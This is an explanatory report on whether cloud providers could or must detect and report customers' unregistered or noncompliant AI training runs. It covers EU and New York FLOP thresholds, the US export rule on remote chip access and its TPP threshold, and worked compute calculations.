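# Cloud providers as monitors of customers' unregistered or noncompliant AI workloads

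## The duties a cloud provider could be given

Cloud providers are firms that rent out computing power in data centres they own or operate. Much AI development runs on their machines, because training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips and most developers would rather rent those than build a data centre. Since 2023, a number of researchers have argued that governments should use this position by legally requiring cloud providers to detect customers whose AI work breaks the rules and, in most versions of the proposal, to report them to an authority. Banks already do something similar with clients who may be laundering money.

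"Monitoring" can mean checking who a customer is, looking at what the customer does, or reporting to a regulator. These are separate duties, and a cloud provider could be required to do the first two without the third.

### Renting chips and counting what they do

Large developers mostly rent through infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the customer runs its own software on rented hardware. The cloud provider supplies the building, power, cooling and network, and bills by the chip-hour (one chip for one hour), but does not normally look at the customer's code or data. Selling access to a finished chatbot is a different business because the seller controls the software. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) excludes that business from its definition of a provider and concentrates on firms that rent out hardware for the most advanced models.

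A workload is a job that a customer runs on rented hardware. The two kinds that matter here are training and serving. Training creates a model by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, as the model processes data. This takes thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. Serving, also called inference, is running the finished model to answer users. It consists of many small jobs and continues for as long as the model has users.

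Legislators measure the scale of training in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication, and the total over a whole training run gives a rough idea of how capable the model will be. The similar-looking FLOP/s is a speed, the number of operations that a chip performs each second. The two connect through a simple product:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × seconds of use × utilisation

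Heim and colleagues say, for example, that a customer would need about 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 days at 34% utilisation (the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice) to reach 10^26 FLOP. But an H100 has a peak speed of roughly 10^15 FLOP/s in the number format common in training, so that many chips would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. About 38,000 chips would reach 10^26 FLOP in the same time at the same utilisation.

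FLOP suits a legal threshold because a developer can estimate it before training starts and a cloud provider can estimate it from the bill. But it is a crude proxy. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less computing, so a fixed threshold becomes less effective over time. For this reason, Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, wanted government and industry to review the threshold regularly. They said it might go down, or might go up if society became better at handling the risks.

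### What a customer could be in breach of

Under Articles 51 and 52 of the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk. Since August 2025, the developer of such a model has had to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition, or of learning that it will. The Act calls the developer the "provider", meaning the firm that develops the model and puts it on the market, not the firm that rents out the chips.

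New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act sets its threshold ten times higher. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill containing that version, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. From 1 January 2027, such a firm may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, as published by Public.Law, the firm must renew the statement every two years, a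 missing statement can cost it $1,000 a day, and the state publishes a list of the firms that have filed. The filing portal opened on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

The EU's notification rule and New York's registration rule both apply to the developer, and neither requires a cloud provider to check whether its customer has complied. A cloud provider that trains its own large models must give the notice for those models, but it does so as a developer.

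A workload is unregistered when its developer had to notify or register with an authority and did not. A noncompliant workload breaks some other rule, such as a ban on serving certain customers or a requirement to carry out a safety step. Under New York's law, only large developers must register, but every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a model, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. A company with little revenue that used more than 10^26 FLOP to train a model and released it without a report would therefore be noncompliant, though it had no duty to register.

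A cloud provider needs different evidence to detect unregistered workloads than to detect noncompliant ones. To suspect that a workload is unregistered, it needs an estimate of the workload's scale and a list of registered names. For many other breaches, the evidence is inside the workload itself. Heim and colleagues concluded that a cloud provider cannot check which data a customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety evaluation, without seeing the customer's code or data.

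### Five duties and four capacities

Heim and colleagues sort the possible roles of a cloud provider into four "capacities". As a securer, it protects models and data from theft and attack. As a record keeper, it collects and stores information about who used its hardware and how much. As a verifier, it actively checks customers and their activities, and as an enforcer, it restricts access for those who break the rules. Because a statute has to specify what a provider must do, five duties are easier to work with than these capacities.

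| Duty | What the law would demand of the cloud provider | Nearest capacity in Heim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer | Verify who the customer is and who owns or controls it | Record keeper, verifier |
| Keep records | Store facts about use, such as chip type, number of chips and hours | Record keeper |
| Look for violations | Examine customers' use for signs of a breach | Verifier |
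| Report | Tell an authority what it knows or suspects | None: they treat reporting separately |
| Refuse service | Withhold, limit or end access | Enforcer |

Security is not on the list because it protects customers rather than monitoring them. Reporting is listed as a separate duty because, according to Heim and colleagues, a cloud provider should in many cases disclose its information only when existing law compels it to, for instance under a warrant. A very large training run, they add, might justify requiring the provider to report without being asked.

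A cloud provider could also be given a reporting duty without a monitoring duty, or the reverse. Under a reporting duty alone, it would have to pass on what its sales staff happened to learn about a customer's unregistered model, but it would not have to examine its usage data. Under a monitoring duty alone, it would have to examine the data but could then deal with the customer privately. Refusing service is also separable from monitoring. Heim and colleagues point out that a provider might cut off a customer because of police intelligence, having found nothing itself, or might find a breach and respond with something milder than disconnection.

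Much of the literature groups several of these duties under the name "know your customer", or KYC. In banking, the core of a KYC check is verifying a client's identity. Microsoft had already called for something similar in AI when Egan and Heim proposed a scheme in 2023 that contains all five duties. It would apply to customers above a threshold set at about the FLOP used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. The cloud provider would verify the customer and its owners, keep records and monitor the customer's use at a high level. It would report anyone matching a government-defined "high-risk" profile and cut off customers the rules excluded.

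Most items in their suggested profile concern identity: a place on a US sanctions or export-control list, strong ties to a country of concern, or money from an unclear source. One concerns conduct, namely a request for far more computing than today's leading models need. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a similar combination, also called KYC, in which cloud providers would log usage, report suspicious activity and deny large amounts of computing to unverified users. A government can, however, require providers to identify customers without requiring them to monitor usage. The US export rules of November 2026 on remote access to chips, for example, depend mainly on who the customer is.

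### One start-up under each duty

Suppose a start-up that plans to sell a general-purpose model in the European Union rents 10,000 H100 chips for 30 days without notifying anyone. The rental comes to 7.2 million chip-hours, or about $14 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. Egan and Heim expect orders in the tens of millions of dollars to go through a sales team rather than a web form, so the cloud provider would know about this order in advance.

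The rental yields about 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation, just over the EU threshold, but only about 0.88 × 10^25 at 34%, which is below it. The start-up would need nearly ten months at the same pace to reach New York's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and even then it would have to register only if its revenue passed $500 million.

A duty to identify the customer would require the cloud provider to collect the start-up's registration documents, its directors' names and its stated purpose, and to verify the identity of anyone who owns at least a quarter of it or exercises substantial control over it. The start-up can supply all of this truthfully without revealing that the notice is missing. Checking the customer against official lists would add little. New York's list will contain only large developers that have filed. The Commission publishes a list of models with systemic risk, but a model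 still in training is unlikely to be on it, so one would expect a lawful customer to be absent from both lists too.

Under a record-keeping duty, the cloud provider would store the type and number of chips a customer used, how long they ran, and perhaps how they were networked. No one would need to look at these records unless the Commission asked how much computing went into a certain model, or the model caused harm and investigators wanted to trace who trained it.

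A duty to look for violations would change the cloud provider's daily work. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, based on accumulated chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, the start-up would trigger the first warning on day 15 and the second on day 24, and would cross 10^25 FLOP on day 29. The provider would then have to find out whether the chip-hours went into training a single model. Egan and Heim note that a developer may use two to four times as much compute in total as the training run itself takes, because development involves repeated trials. If the total were four times the run, the start-up's actual run could be as small as 0.26 × 10^25 FLOP. Heim and colleagues would let the provider ask the customer to account for its use, for instance by showing that it had trained several small models, and check the answer against what the hardware did.

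Even a correct finding that the start-up had passed 10^25 FLOP would not prove a breach. If the start-up learned only on day 29 that it would cross the line, its two-week deadline falls on day 43, after the rental has ended. If it planned from the beginning to cross, the deadline passed on day 14. Whether the start-up is in breach on day 20 therefore depends on what its managers expected, which chip-hour records do not show.

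How much this matters to a reporting duty depends on the wording. If a rule required cloud providers to report every customer whose estimated use passes 10^25 FLOP, the provider would file on day 29 and the Commission would establish whether a notice was due. If the rule instead required reports of suspected breaches, the provider would have to judge the start-up's intentions and its plans for the European market, and might report a customer that had done nothing wrong. The first rule produces more reports on lawful customers but requires far less legal judgment from the provider.

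A duty to refuse service could apply near the end of a job or before it starts. A cloud provider acting near the end would suspend the job on day 29, when nearly all the work is done. Heim and colleagues describe an earlier check, in which the customer must prove that it has notified the government before it gets the computing power. This removes most of the investigation, but the provider must still determine who needs to show proof. The start-up could say that it will stop at 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP, and the provider would again have to count chip-hours to see whether it did.

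### The case for an intermediary

Governments have long given private firms tasks like these. As precedents, Heim and colleagues cite airlines, which verify passengers and turn some away, and telecommunications companies, which in several countries must retain data about their customers. Their argument for giving cloud providers similar duties rests on four premises, and evidence since 2024 bears on each.

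1. Training a large model needs rented hardware. Heim and colleagues based this on the cost of data centres and on the need, with the methods of the time, to keep all the chips in one place. They knew of the main exception, developers that own their hardware, and wanted in-house use covered as well. The need for a single site has since weakened. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, finds that recent methods have made it more feasible to carry out large training runs on scattered collections of hardware, and concludes that regulators must design their rules to detect this. A developer that spreads a run over several clusters may still rent every chip. But if the clusters belong to different firms, none of them need see a job of remarkable size.

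2. Few firms can rent out hardware on that scale. Heim and colleagues list fewer than a dozen of the largest operators, among them Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, and contrast them with the far greater number of banks under KYC rules. The premise is stronger for training than for serving. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that the same cloud providers handle both, but also reports an argument by Alexander that capable open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, make control through the cloud partly obsolete, because people can run them in so many places. *Beyond Training* itself draws the moderate conclusion that intermediaries are necessary but insufficient.

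3. Cloud providers already hold the relevant records. For chip-hours this is close to certain, since they could not send a bill without them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) agrees, citing earlier work, that their existing data cover the core indicators a regulator would need, and adds that a customer can divide its work among several firms or countries so that each holds only a fragment. Records of use are also not records of purpose, and inferring the purpose is harder and less certain. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) raises this problem for serving: a customer who misuses a model, say to find weaknesses in software, may not use enough computing to stand out. It also questions whether cloud providers could lawfully and profitably monitor on the scale required.

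4. Developers' own reports may be unreliable. Heim and colleagues observed that governments rely largely on what AI companies choose to disclose, and that the incentive to obscure the facts is growing. New York's legislature took a similar view of voluntary disclosure: a finding in the New York State Senate's bill complains that not all developers provide consistent and sufficient information. That is a reason to make disclosure mandatory, which the RAISE Act does, and it leaves open how many developers will ignore a mandatory rule. No one can know that before the registration deadline has passed. The state can act against firms that fail to register, but Infobae reports that a spokeswoman gave no details of how it would do so, and a cloud provider's records are one obvious place to look for them. Those records are a useful check only if the firm that keeps them is independent of the developer.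 Some of the largest pairs are not at arm's length: Heim and colleagues themselves point to OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft and to Anthropic's ties with Amazon and Google.

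## What the rules require today

In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring American cloud providers to tell it about certain foreign customers who trained large AI models. This is the closest the United States has come to making cloud providers report AI workloads, but the department does not appear to have made the proposal final. It has since adopted a different rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026. Under that rule, data centres outside the United States may need a licence to give Chinese and some other foreign companies large amounts of computing power. It contains no general duty to report what the customer runs.

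### The 2024 proposal

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, issued the proposal. *U.S. Department of Commerce Publishes Proposed Rule* (Rapa and Evans, 2024) describes the proposal's aim as preventing foreign actors from using American IaaS for malicious cyber activity. The proposal applied to American cloud providers and foreign resellers of their services.

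According to *BIS Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* (2024), one part of the proposal would have required each American provider to maintain a written Customer Identification Program, with procedures for identifying current and prospective customers and verifying their identities. The concern was foreign customers, but a provider has to ask all its customers to find out which ones are foreign.

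The other part would have required a provider to file a report when it knew that a foreign customer's transaction had led, or could lead, to the training of a large model with capabilities useful in cyberattacks. The proposed deadline was 15 days. The report would have identified the customer and given the estimated number of operations in the training run, its expected start and finish dates, and the customer's precautions against theft of the model's weights. The provider would have had to ask the customer for most of this information, apart from the number of operations.

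The proposal was based on two presidential orders. Executive Order 13984, which Donald Trump signed in January 2021, required the Commerce Department to write identification and record-keeping rules for American IaaS providers with foreign customers. As LexBlog reports, it also directed the department to consult other agencies about restricting foreign persons and jurisdictions that used American IaaS for serious malicious cyber activity. The order dealt with hackers who rent servers and did not address AI training.

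The AI reports came from Executive Order 14110, which Joe Biden signed in October 2023. Under the order's provisional test, a model counted only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster in a single data centre with a peak speed of 10^20 operations per second. Such a cluster would hold about 100,000 H100s. A customer with 38,000 H100s could pass 10^26 operations in 90 days, but would have fallen outside the test because its cluster was too small.

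Trump rescinded Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, which removed the instruction behind the AI reports. Order 13984 does not depend on Order 14110 and could still support the identity programme. But the 2024 proposal binds nobody until the department issues it in final form, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, did not do so. That rule amends only the export regulations, whereas the 2024 proposal would have created separate rules for IaaS.

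### How renting escaped the export rules

Export controls restrict who may receive certain goods, software and technology. For years, BIS held that renting out computing power involved none of these. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. BIS reasoned, in a passage quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), that the provider of such a service ships or transmits nothing to the user. The chip stays where it is, and the customer receives only the results of the calculations.

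This mattered more once the United States began to restrict sales of AI chips to China. According to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), before November 2026 exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, and to send them anywhere to a company that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in China or another restricted country. A Chinese company therefore could not freely buy the chips, but it could apparently rent them from someone else's data centre in Malaysia or Singapore. An analysis in The National Law Review (2026) links this option to the rapid growth of chip imports into Southeast Asia, while acknowledging that smuggling into China probably explains some of it.

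The Biden administration addressed the wider problem with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) revised the controls on advanced chips and added one on the weights of certain closed models. It would have required licences worldwide, with different treatment for different groups of countries. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally repealed it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the control on model weights, two licence exceptions and a scheme for pre-approved data centres among the parts removed. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that some of the old framework remains, including the worldwide scope of a rule on foreign-made products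 that depend on American technology.

BIS also now maintains that some past rentals to Chinese companies were already unlawful. An October 2023 rule required a licence for advanced chips that went to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. BIS reads those words as covering chips whose computing power goes to such an entity. According to The National Law Review, this reading applies where the restricted company is the data centre's main user, judged by a 50% test. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about past rentals contestable, and lawyers also dispute whether the department has any authority over the rental of computing power.

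### When a licence is needed

The new control is in § 744.24 of the export regulations. A firm needs a licence from BIS when four conditions hold together.

1. The item is an advanced AI chip, a server containing such chips, or related software or technology.
2. The firm exports the item, re-exports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country.
3. At that time, the firm has "knowledge" that the item is destined for a data centre that provides, or will provide, access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP.
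4. That access is to or for companies with headquarters in Macau or a country in Group D:5, or with an ultimate parent there.

Group D:5 consists of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Morrison Foerster notes that China here includes Hong Kong. Under the export regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable. The control applies to data centres in any foreign country, including close allies of the United States. No licence exceptions are available, but BIS will consider licence applications case by case.

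The rule can apply to a cloud provider even after it has bought its chips, because a "transfer" includes a change of use. If a foreign data centre lawfully installs chips for one set of customers and later uses them to give Chinese companies access above the threshold, that counts as a transfer, even though no chip has moved. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in the rule's preamble that the data centre's owner or operator, or any other party making the transfer, must obtain the licence. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), this duty applies even to a firm that had no part in the original export.

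Operators cannot avoid the restrictions by building American chips into foreign-made servers. Export regulations normally exempt foreign products with only a small proportion of American parts, but the exemption does not apply when a firm has the knowledge that triggers the restrictions.

### What 12,000,000 aggregate TPP means

TPP stands for "total processing performance" and is a measure of one chip's speed. Export officials calculate it from the manufacturer's figures:

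TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions × bit length

The formula begins with a 2 because a multiply-accumulate operation consists of two operations, a multiplication followed by an addition. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. An H100 can perform about 495 trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or roughly 15,800 (more exactly, 15,832). Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips in a group.

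BIS did not translate its threshold into numbers of chips. The National Law Review gives these estimates:

| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X chip | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack (72 B200 chips) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
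| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 B300 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The same estimates put the threshold at 95 standard servers with eight H100s each. The AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed annual shipments of 26,900,000 TPP per customer without a licence, or about 1,700 advanced chips, whereas the new threshold applies to the computing power that restricted companies can use.

The threshold also differs from the FLOP thresholds in the EU's AI Act and New York's RAISE Act because it measures computing capacity rather than the amount of computation performed. A Chinese company that rents 800 H100s for a single day passes 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, though at 40% utilisation its chips perform less than 0.3% of the EU's 10^25 FLOP. If it rents 750 H100s for two years at the same utilisation, it stays below the export threshold but can perform about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. A cloud provider that monitored only aggregate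 TPP would therefore miss some of the training runs that interest AI regulators and flag many jobs of no interest to them.

### Linked sites and customers' customers

BIS counts a customer's access through one data centre or through "linked data centres", because a limit on each building would be easy to avoid by dividing the work among several. Data centres are linked if their physical or digital connections let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Cloud providers commonly connect their sites this way, so they will have to add up what a customer can use across the network. Two buildings with the same owner are not necessarily linked, and Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing power that serves restricted customers from the rest.

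According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the rule does not clearly resolve whether an operator must combine the computing power it rents to different customers. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s, each is well below the threshold, but together they have about 12.7 million aggregate TPP. A cautious operator would combine them, which means keeping a running total for all its restricted customers as well as one for each account.

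The rule also covers indirect access. In the preamble, BIS describes a data centre that sells computing power to an unrestricted customer, which then trains, helps to train or supplies a model for a restricted company. If the relevant firm has knowledge of such an arrangement, the computing power counts as being for the restricted company. A provider that checked only the name on its own contract would miss this, so it would have to ask whom its customer works for. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that some firms will need to amend their contracts to get the answers.

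At this point, the rule comes closer to a duty to look at workloads. A provider can use documents to check whether a customer has Chinese owners, but to tell whether the customer is training a model for a Chinese client, it needs to know what the customer is doing with the chips. The provider might learn this from a contract, a conversation or a public announcement, but it can't tell from how busy the chips are who will receive the finished model.

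### Evidence and silence

For ordinary exports, the *Know your customer guidance* from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) places no general duty on an exporter to verify what its customer says, unless the exporter sees "red flags" (signs that something may be wrong). Under the November 2026 rule, however, a chip seller that wants to show it lacked knowledge should obtain information about the foreign data centre's own know-your-customer checks and be able to give it to BIS. This includes whether persons in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly own or control any of the data centre's customers.

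The checks extend further than the licence trigger, which depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. A company in Singapore with a Singaporean parent and a large Chinese shareholder might not meet the trigger, but the data centre's operator would still need to know about the shareholder. BIS explains in the preamble that a Chinese company might otherwise avoid the rule by restructuring or spinning off a business. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the restricted group more broadly, as including entities that Chinese owners control, so a provider would be unwise to check only where a customer has its headquarters.

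If the data centre refuses to provide enough information, or cannot because its tenants will not disclose their owners, that is itself a red flag. BIS then presumes that the seller knows of the prohibited use, and the seller must resolve the doubt before going ahead.

This gives the chip seller a large part in enforcement. BIS has few ways to question the tenants of a private data centre in another country, but it can punish an American exporter, and the exporter can withhold chips that the data centre needs. The pressure should be strongest on operators that are expanding, because an operator that plans to buy no more chips has no seller to satisfy. Such an operator still needs a licence if it knowingly begins a prohibited use, but somebody would have to discover the use.

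The records stay mostly with private companies. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters should obtain and keep records of the data centre's KYC checks. Exporters are expected to show BIS these records on request, but not to submit a list of every tenant. When they ship without a licence in the circumstances the rule specifies, they must also warn recipients that a later change to the restricted use will require a licence.

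The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already attached KYC conditions to another kind of export. In January 2026, it began reviewing applications to sell chips such as the Nvidia H200 to users in China and Macau case by case, on conditions that included customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote access. In both cases, BIS uses permission to buy chips to restrict who may later log in to them.

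### A Chinese-owned tenant in Malaysia

Suppose a Malaysian cloud provider has 2,000 H100s in a data centre that is not linked to any other site. One tenant, a Singapore company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in Beijing, rents 500 of the chips, which give it 7,916,000 aggregate TPP. Its Chinese parent makes it a restricted customer, but its computing power is below the threshold. It also uses only a quarter of the data centre's chips, so it does not meet the 50% test under BIS's older rule.

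In March 2027, the tenant asks for another 300 chips, which would bring its total to 800, or 12,665,600 aggregate TPP. The cloud provider must obtain a licence before it agrees, even though the chips are already in the building and neither company is American. It could instead offer 257 more chips, for a total of 757, just under the threshold. The calculation is the same whether the tenant is training a powerful model or running weather forecasts.

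The tenant's purpose does matter in one case, because the licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as software that chooses which products an online shop displays or which videos a social network shows. If the 800 chips ran only such software, the provider might qualify for the exclusion. But it would have to meet reporting requirements, and the exclusion does not cover systems that incorporate generative models, according to The Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026). The provider would therefore need some assurance about what the tenant's software does, which it does not normally see.

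If the data centre had only 900 H100s, the tenant's 500 would be more than half of them. On the bureau's reading of its 2023 rule, the provider could then have a compliance problem even though the tenant was far below 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. A provider may therefore face more legal risk from a large Chinese tenant in a small data centre than from the same tenant in a large one.

If the provider instead wants to buy 1,000 more H100s, a separate part of the November 2026 rule applies. BIS now requires a licence for advanced chips that go to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it considers the risk of diversion to restricted users unacceptable. A Malaysian provider with no American parent needs a licence for this purchase even if it has no Chinese tenants. The seller will also want to see the provider's customer checks.

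If a US-headquartered cloud provider had owned the data centre in Malaysia, an exclusion from the licence requirement for those five countries would have let it bring in the 1,000 chips without a licence, provided the necessary reports were filed. It would still have needed a licence to let the Chinese-owned tenant use 800 H100s, because the limit on serving Chinese companies applies to US providers too.

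### The 90-day transition

A data centre that was already serving Chinese companies on a large scale when the rule was published, and wants to continue, must obtain a licence within 90 days of 19 November 2026, that is, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stresses that applying by that date is not enough. An operator could therefore apply in good time and still miss the deadline because BIS had not decided.

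The transition provision covers data centres that provide a "significant volume" of computing power, but does not expressly define that phrase. The licence trigger is 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, and several law firms use that figure for the transition as well, though Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer regard the relationship between the two provisions as unclear. A Malaysian provider that had rented 800 H100s to the Chinese-owned tenant since 2025 would exceed that figure and would be well advised to seek a licence on either reading. If it had rented 700, it would fall below the figure and have more difficulty deciding whether to seek one.

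BIS issued the rule as an "interim final rule", which takes effect at once while the public can still comment. Comments are due by 19 January 2027, about a month before the licensing deadline, and firms must comply in the meantime. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on several points, including the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites, so these details may change.

### The reports it does require

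The rule requires reporting only as a condition of using its exclusions. An exporter that uses an exclusion to ship chips without a licence to a US-headquartered company's data centre in Malaysia or one of the other four countries must report monthly to BIS. Because these reports cover shipments of equipment, they can help BIS detect smuggling by showing where chips have gone and who received them, but they are poor evidence of what the data centre's customers do with the chips months later.

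The exclusion for recommender systems also has reporting requirements. These reports are more closely tied to the workload, because the exclusion depends on what the system does. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* directs companies to a separate page for the reports that exclusions require and says the instructions may change.

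A licence application also gives the government information, since the Malaysian provider would have to disclose its plan to rent 800 chips to a Chinese-owned tenant. But the provider applies before the service begins, and for its own benefit. If it turned the customer away, the rule, as BIS and the law firms describe it, would not require it to report the request to anyone. In banking, by contrast, a refused transaction may itself be a reason for a report.

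Of the five duties a cloud provider could be given, the November 2026 rule relies mainly on identifying customers, keeping records and refusing service without a licence, and least on reporting. It gives data centres some reason to look for violations, because they must notice when a customer's access grows or when an intermediary is working for a Chinese company.

### What falls outside the rule

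The new control most clearly omits data centres in the United States. An export is a movement out of the country, and the regulations define an in-country transfer as a change within a foreign country, so chips in a Virginia data centre have undergone neither. The National Law Review therefore concludes that the control, by its terms, does not cover computing power rented from a facility in the United States. The 12,000,000 threshold does not bar a Chinese customer from renting there, though other sanctions or export rules may bar a particular customer.

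The same tenant that needs a licence for 800 H100s in Malaysia needs none under § 744.24 for 800 in Virginia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to circumvent existing restrictions. The difference is harder to explain if the aim is to deny Chinese companies large amounts of American computing power. The 2024 proposal would have partly filled this gap by requiring American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers.

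Small rentals are also outside the rule. In August 2024, Reuters reported from Chinese tender documents that Shenzhen University had spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) through an intermediary on an Amazon Web Services account with access to Nvidia A100 and H100 chips. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that would pay for about 19 H100s for a month, far fewer than the 758 needed to cross the threshold. Even if a provider had traced the account to the university, that rental alone would have given it no reason to seek a licence under the new control.

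The rule does not depend on whether a workload is unregistered or unsafe. A French company with no connection to a restricted country could rent 50,000 H100s in Malaysia, train a model well above 10^25 FLOP and never notify the European Commission, all without triggering the new licence requirement. Even if the cloud provider knows exactly how many chips the company used and that it failed to give notice, the rule does not require the provider to tell the Commission, BIS or anyone else. A Chinese company that has registered every model it trains and passed every safety test still needs a licence once its access in a foreign data centre exceeds 12,000,000 aggregate TPP.

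Some of the same information could serve both sets of rules. A provider that adds up a customer's chips across linked sites has some of the data it needs to estimate FLOP, and its KYC files would help a regulator find the company behind an account. But § 744.24 does not require the provider to gather the remaining evidence of an unregistered workload. It would need that evidence for American, European and Malaysian customers as well as Chinese ones.

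### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered giving BIS clearer powers over rented computing. The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind most of BIS's export rules, to let the government control remote access to an item as well as its export. WilmerHale still described it as a proposed act on 18 November 2026. Unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

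BIS urged Congress to pass the bill, apparently because it believed it needed new authority, and then issued a rule on remote access although the bill had not been enacted. Enactment would give the bureau a firmer legal basis for regulating foreign rentals. It would not by itself require cloud providers to report unregistered or unsafe workloads, because the bureau's power concerns who may gain access to controlled technology. Congress or another agency would have to create that reporting duty.

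### Other jurisdictions

The European Union's AI Act leaves notification to developers, but other EU laws give cloud providers some reporting duties. The NIS2 Directive, a cybersecurity law, requires them to report significant incidents that affect their own services. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires firms that host customers' information to inform the authorities when they become aware of information that makes them suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety. A missing notice under the AI Act would not raise such a suspicion, though an AI workload conceivably could.

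The United Kingdom's Network and Information SystemsRegulations require cloud providers to report serious incidents affecting their own services, but not to report customers whose AI work breaks a rule. China requires hosting firms to check that a website has completed its official filing before they put it online. A government could adapt this kind of register check for AI, but China's register lists websites and does not show which models a customer is training.

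## What a provider can detect

A cloud provider can count the chips and hours a customer uses, and it can often infer whether the customer is training a model or serving one. Legislators who want reports about large training runs can therefore rely mostly on evidence providers already hold, but reports about training data or skipped safety tests would require other evidence.

### Accounts and bills

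The least intrusive evidence is the customer's account information. Providers typically collect names, billing addresses, card details, IP addresses and access times, according to Heim and colleagues, who drew on interviews and the privacy policies of large and small providers. A customer can falsify much of this, and even accurate details only identify who is paying and where they log in from.

A customer's bill records chip types and chip-hours, which the customer can hardly alter because the provider allocates the machines. This is enough to rule out nearly all customers without looking at them more closely. Eight H100s running at 40% utilisation would need about 99 years to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so a provider looking for models above that threshold can ignore a customer who rents eight chips for a month. Heim and colleagues recommend a filter of this kind.

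A provider cannot tell from the number of chips alone what the few remaining customers use them for. A company with a popular chatbot may need thousands of chips to answer its users. Some scientific and graphics work runs on the same kind of chips, and a customer may reserve chips and leave them idle.

### From chip-hours to FLOP

Heim and colleagues use the term "compute accounting" for estimating how much computation a customer has performed. For 10,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, running at 40% utilisation, the product of chips, speed, time and utilisation works out as follows:

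10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second

10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 25 million seconds, or about 290 days

Utilisation is the weak point, because the bill does not show it. A modest error moves the date by more than a week:

| Utilisation of 10,000 chips | Days to 10^25 FLOP | Days to 10^26 FLOP |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% | 39 | 386 |
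| 40% | 29 | 289 |
| 50% | 23 | 231 |

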